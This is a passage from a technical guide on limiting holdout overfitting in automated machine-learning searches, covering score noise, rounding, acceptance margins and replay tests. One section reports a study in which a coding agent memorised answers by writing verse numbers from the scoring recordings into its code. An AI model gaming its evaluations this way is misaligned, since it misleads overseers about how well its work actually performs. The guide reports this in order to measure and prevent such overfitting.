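Rounding to the nearest point turns 0.9437 into 0.94 every time, so repeating the query can't recover the missing 0.37 points. If the program adds noise before rounding, it sometimes returns 0.95 or 0.93 instead, and the average of many answers approaches 0.9437. Normal noise of half a step leaves almost no bias, as seed noise did in the Bayesian optimization example. Uniform noise exactly one step wide removes the bias completely, because the program then returns 0.95 in 37% of cases and 0.94 in the rest.

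This helps a Bayesian optimizer most, because the optimizer averages over neighboring settings without repeating any query. Simple comparisons become slower. With half a point of noise and a one-point step, telling 0.9410 from 0.9437 at two standard errors would take about 37 answers for each candidate.

The order matters for protection as well. If the program rounds first, a change in one holdout example can move the score by a full step of 0.01, while the exact accuracy on 5,000 examples would change by only 0.0002. The same guarantee then needs 50 times as much noise. If the program adds noise first, it can round the result to any step without affecting the guarantee. Uniform noise needs care because it can't provide a strong guarantee in either order. For example, a score of exactly 0.94 would never come back as 0.95, so a single 0.95 proves that the true score is above 0.94.

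#### Why repeats are not free

Averaging repeated answers recovers detail only because each new answer reveals a little more about the holdout. With normal noise, k answers with noise τ use the same privacy budget as one answer with noise τ/√k, so repeating a query gives the same precision as requesting one more precise answer. With Laplace noise and the simple composition rule, repeating is less efficient. Averaging nine answers cuts the noise to a third, while a single answer with the same total ε has a ninth of the noise. A search that needs a more precise score should therefore request one precise answer instead of averaging several noisy ones.

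If the program stores its answers and returns the same one for the same predictions, repeated queries reveal nothing new, and the operator needs to count only distinct candidates. But an unlucky draw then becomes permanent. With one point of noise, a candidate that is half a point better than its rival will look worse 36% of the time, and scoring them again won't correct the mistake.

Storing past scores does not stop a search that changes one prediction per submission. Each near-copy has almost the same true score but draws new noise, so averaging 100 near-copies reduces one point of noise to 0.1. Giving all near-copies the same noise is worse, because the search could subtract two of their scores, cancel the noise, and see whether the changed prediction was right. An operator can avoid both problems by adding fresh noise for each distinct set of predictions and limiting how many sets the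 search may submit.

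## Testing a setting before it is used

The formulas in the earlier sections assume normally distributed errors and a steady supply of similar proposals, conditions that real searches only roughly meet. An operator can check a setting directly by running the search many times on precomputed scores. Only training the candidates takes much compute, and they need to be trained only once because every later run looks up their scores.

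### Replaying a search on stored scores

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Critic Can Hurt*, built such a test to find out whether advice from a language model helps an automated search. For each of 12 public datasets, they took 96 training recipes, each combining a model family, a set of feature transformations and a hyperparameter preset. Before any search began, they trained all 96 and stored a validation score and a test score for each. When a search picked a recipe, it received only the validation score. After eight rounds, they used the hidden test score to evaluate the recipe with the best validation score.

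The same design can test noise levels, rounding steps and margins:

1. The operator trains about 100 candidates that cover the range the search will explore, including poor ones.
2. The operator stores each candidate's answer to every example in a large labelled pool that training never used.
3. Each replay draws a holdout of the intended size from the pool at random and treats the rest as fresh data.
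4. The search runs on the stored answers, with one noise level, rounding step or margin applied to every holdout score.
5. After each evaluation, the program records the incumbent's score on the holdout and on the fresh data.
6. The operator repeats this about 1,000 times per setting, with new holdouts and new random choices, and averages the results.

Du and colleagues stored scores from a single split, so their error bars for each dataset cover only the randomness of the search. Storing each candidate's answers instead lets the operator also redraw the holdout. This matters for rounding and margins, which always return the same result for the same score. With five-minute training runs, 96 candidates take eight hours to train, and the 12,000 replays used to test 12 settings then require no more training.

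The operator plots the average fresh score against the number of evaluations, with one curve for each setting and one for exact scores. The vertical distance between two curves at the planned budget is the added regret. The horizontal distance is the number of extra evaluations needed to reach the same result. For random search, the curves should roughly follow the best-of-K formula, which helps check the program. A keep-if-better loop can replay on a grid of recipes by moving to a neighbour that differs in one choice.

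Two controls from Du and colleagues' design are worth copying. They ran random search twice with different seeds, which shows how much results can differ by chance when the settings are identical. They also ran an ideal search that always picked the untried recipe with the highest validation score, to see how much a search could gain. On all 12 datasets, this search beat random search by less than 0.01 in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

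Replaying a search can show differences between settings only if the candidates differ enough for a good search to clearly beat a random one. When Du and colleagues replaced every choice of a good hill-climbing search with a random one, the final AUC fell by less than 0.005. With so little to gain from a good search, almost nothing looked harmful. An operator who replayed a search on such candidates with added noise would conclude that any amount of noise was safe.

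Errors that always point the wrong way did much more damage. When Du and colleagues deliberately replaced choices with poor ones, the search on most datasets withstood it until poor choices made up 60% to 90% of rounds. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, chose the recipes, it ended below random search on seven of eight datasets and lost 0.245 on one of them. Added noise causes errors in both directions, but a leaderboard that returns the old best score causes errors in one direction when a Bayesian optimizer records that score as the new candidate's own. A replay should therefore handle each reply the way the optimizer actually does.

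The replay should use the same budget as the planned search. The 0.245 loss disappeared when Du and colleagues used 250 recipes and 20 rounds instead of 96 recipes and eight rounds, but they changed both numbers together and can't tell which one mattered.

### What a replay leaves out

Replay works best for random search, for successive halving (if the operator stores answers at each training length) and for Bayesian optimization over the stored candidates. An agent is harder to replay because, when it sees different scores, it proposes different candidates, which the stored set doesn't contain.

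Du and colleagues partly avoided this problem by giving the language model the scores so far and a menu of untried recipes. An operator could do the same with protected scores, using one model call per round. This would measure how well the agent chooses when its scores are imprecise, but not what it would have invented after a near miss.

A replay also understates overfitting. If the operator fixed 96 candidates before seeing any score, the counting formula limits the error to 2.9 points on 5,000 examples, whatever the search does. A live agent can write code that overfits the holdout by far more than that. Replay therefore measures lost progress well but captures only part of the overfitting that a setting prevents, so a setting for an agent also needs some live runs, judged on fresh data.

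### The net effect of one margin

When a margin rejects a change that exact scores would have let through, the search either misses a real gain or avoids a loss. The fresh data in a replay show which, so the program can add up both:

net effect = losses avoided − real gains missed

Suppose a search has 100 optional changes to a training script. It scores each one alone against the same baseline and switches on every change that scores better. The true effects average −0.1 points with a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the earlier keep-if-better example, and add up when combined. Each change alters 4% of the predictions. The table shows how an acceptance margin of one point affects the final model.

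| | 500 holdout examples | 5,000 holdout examples |
|---|---|---|
| Error of one comparison | 0.89 points | 0.28 points |
| Real gains missed | 3.1 points | 6.2 points |
| Losses avoided | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Net effect | +1.5 points | −4.2 points |

On the small holdout, the search without a margin switches on about 46 changes, and the final model is 0.8 points worse than the baseline. With the margin, it switches on about 12, and the final model is 0.7 points better than the baseline. On the larger holdout, the search rejects most harmful changes using exact scores alone, so adding the margin mainly blocks good ones.

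The margin's effect also depends on the number of queries. With ten optional changes instead of 100, it would gain only 0.15 points on the small holdout, a difference few operators could detect. On the larger holdout, more queries only increase the loss.

Noise would not have helped this search on either holdout. Adding one point of noise to each score lowers the result on 500 examples from −0.8 points to −2.7. Noise helps mainly against a search that can exploit exact scores, as the majority-vote attack does.

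### How much overfitting there is to avoid

Protection against overfitting can only recover the performance that overfitting would have lost, and on large holdouts that loss has usually been small. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle scores submissions on a public part of the test set during a competition and on a private part at the end. If teams had overfitted the public part, their private scores would be lower than their public ones.

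The average difference between public and private scores was within two points in most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, and it was positive about as often as negative. Five competitions had larger gaps, but four of them had very little test data (one drew on only seven people), and the fifth had public and private parts that contained different kinds of data. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four busiest competitions, the two largest deviations were about one point, and one of them was in the teams' favor. The busiest had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public examples. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting.

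Hyperparameter tuning on small datasets is riskier. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* defines overtuning as the true error of the final incumbent minus the lowest true error of any incumbent during the search. Dividing this by the largest improvement over the first configuration gives relative overtuning. If the first configuration has a true error of 20%, the best incumbent 16% and the final one 17%, relative overtuning is 0.25, meaning the search lost a quarter of its largest improvement. A value above 1 means that the final configuration has a higher true error than the first.

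The paper computed this for seven published collections of tuning runs. It left out the 38.5% of runs that never improved the test score by more than 0.001. Of the rest, about 60% showed no overtuning, 70% lost less than a tenth of their progress, and 10% ended worse than their first configuration. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs overtuned and over 15% did so severely.

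One of those two collections varied the conditions systematically, in 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each. Having 5,000 labelled examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of any overtuning. The odds were five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible tree-based model, as for a linear model. Longer searches overtuned more often, until the rate levelled off. Repeated cross-validation, which averages over several splits, lowered overtuning and regret. An operator with little data may therefore gain more from improving the scores than from making them less precise.

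Overtuning measures the gap between the final choice and the best past incumbent, so it is also the most that any rule for choosing among past incumbents could recover. A margin or a cap will recover less. In Lévesque's 2018 study of tuning on 118 datasets, which the paper discusses, setting aside an extra selection set made the final models worse.

Agents can overfit in a way that tuners can't, by writing the answers into their code. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each made three runs of a keep-if-better loop to improve a program that identifies Quran verses in faulty speech transcripts. On the 258 recordings used for scoring, Codex reached an average error score of 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Claude Code (an empty program scores 2). But Codex's final programs had 19, 39 and 41 verse numbers written into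 the code, some of them to answer a single recording, while Claude Code's had none.

Noise or rounding in the score would not have kept memorized verse numbers out of the programs, because the scoring program printed the correct verses after each miss. Askarbekuly and colleagues removed those answers, hid 107 recordings from the agents, told them about the hidden set and isolated the runs from one another. The memorized verse numbers then disappeared from all the programs. Since they made the four changes together, the experiment doesn't show which one was responsible.

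In the new runs, Codex still pushed its score on the visible recordings far below its score on the hidden ones, to 0.0075 against 0.087 in one run. But its programs averaged an error of 0.085 on the hidden recordings, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code's, leaving out a component that rested on only two of those recordings. The extra effort on the visible recordings was mostly wasted but did not make the programs worse. Less precise scores might have saved some of that effort. Bertran and colleagues' agents likewise lost nothing from receiving exact scores.

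### Reshuffled splits

Tuners usually score every configuration on the same validation examples. Drawing a new split of training and validation data for each configuration adds noise, but it improved tuning in careful tests by Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), reported in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*.

With 500 labelled examples and a fifth of them held out, reshuffling the split for each configuration still leaves every score resting on 100 examples, so no single score becomes less accurate. But two configurations then share only about 20 of those examples, so their errors are much less alike. A fixed split may happen to suit a whole region of mediocre settings and make all their scores too high. Reshuffling makes the search less likely to favor such a region, because its settings are less likely to all score too high at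 once.

Nagler and colleagues proved a limit on regret that captures both sides:

expected regret ≤ σ√d × (8 + B − A)

Here σ is the error of a score and d is the number of hyperparameters. B reflects the chance that a bad setting looks good by luck, and A reflects the chance that a setting close to the best one does. Reshuffling raises both. It can help when the scores are noisy and many settings are nearly as good as the best, because then A can increase. It hurts when the best setting is clearly better than the others, or when the errors of different settings were already so alike that they hardly affected the ranking. A simulation with 10,000 repetitions per case followed this pattern.

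The main experiment tuned four kinds of model on ten tabular datasets, using 500 random configurations and 500 to 5,000 labelled examples. When the goal was AUC, reshuffling substantially improved the results from a single validation split, bringing them close to those of standard five-fold cross-validation, which trains five models per configuration instead of one. Reshuffling also helped two Bayesian optimizers. It made little difference to cross-validation, which already uses every example. On small datasets, reshuffling usually made results worse when the goal was log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

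These results do not support adding random numbers to scores from a fixed holdout. Reshuffling replaces much of the error that candidates share with separate errors, whereas added noise leaves the shared error in place and adds more. Reshuffling also suits searches over very different configurations better than loops that make small edits, because those loops would lose the precision of a paired comparison. An operator can include reshuffling in a replay by training each candidate on several splits, which takes several times the compute.

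### Signs of a wrong setting

To help tell whether a search has stalled, the replay shows how long a run of rejections is normal for each setting. With 500 holdout examples and a one-point margin, the search accepts about 12% of changes, so 30 rejections in a row would happen only 2% of the time. With 5,000 examples and the same margin, it accepts fewer than one change in 250, so 30 rejections in a row are normal. The operator can also submit a change known to be good, such as one from the stored set. If the scoring program rejects it repeatedly under fresh noise or new holdouts, the setting is too coarse.

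The operator can score accepted changes again on fresh data, but should expect most of the measured gain to vanish when the holdout is small. In the same example, accepted changes have an average measured gain of 1.5 points and an average true gain of 0.06. The acceptance margin still helps, because without it the average accepted change makes the model slightly worse. If the accepted changes together have a true gain of zero or less, the margin is too narrow or the noise too heavy.

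The size of the gap between validation and fresh scores is a poor guide on its own. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* reports that, when optimizing AUC on a single holdout, reshuffling the splits widened the gap by 0.055 but lowered regret by 0.006, so the models improved. A gap is a warning when the holdout score keeps rising while the fresh score stalls or falls. This happened to Bertran and colleagues' agents when they had access to the holdout examples and instructions to maximize the validation score. Roelofs and colleagues looked separately at each team's first submission, which the leaderboard had influenced least. An operator can similarly check whether the gap is widening by comparing the first ten candidates with the latest ten.

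These checks use up fresh data. If the operator adjusts the setting after every check, the fresh data become another holdout, so the checks should be few and fixed in advance.

### How many runs are enough

Replays take so little compute that their number rarely matters. Two settings should be replayed on the same holdouts with the same random choices, so that the noise they share cancels when their scores are compared. If the difference between their final scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across replays, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 points at the 5% significance level takes about 200 replays (7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01).

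More replays can't show whether the result holds on other tasks, because they all draw on the same candidates and the same pool of examples, so the operator needs several datasets. Du and colleagues applied a sign-flip test to their eight datasets. If the language model's choices had made no difference, each dataset's result would have been equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns of signs. Two of these patterns produced an average loss at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value was 2/256, or 0.008. With n datasets the smallest possible p-value is 1/2ⁿ, so an operator needs at least five to get below 0.05.

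Live agent runs are the expensive part of testing a setting. With three runs of each of two settings, there are only 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three, so the one-sided p-value is 0.05 even if every run of one setting beats every run of the other. Askarbekuly and colleagues note this limit in their own experiment and rely instead on the code the agents wrote. Four runs of each setting lower the smallest possible p-value to 1/70.

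Detecting a real difference with statistical significance usually takes more runs. The averages on the hidden recordings were 0.121 and 0.085, but scores varied a good deal between Claude Code's runs and very little between Codex's. By the formula that Zeng and colleagues use, confirming a difference of that size would take about nine runs of each agent. An operator might therefore use replays to narrow a dozen settings down to one, then use the live runs to compare it with exact scores. The winner's curse applies to settings too, so the operator should pick the best one on some datasets and confirm it on others.
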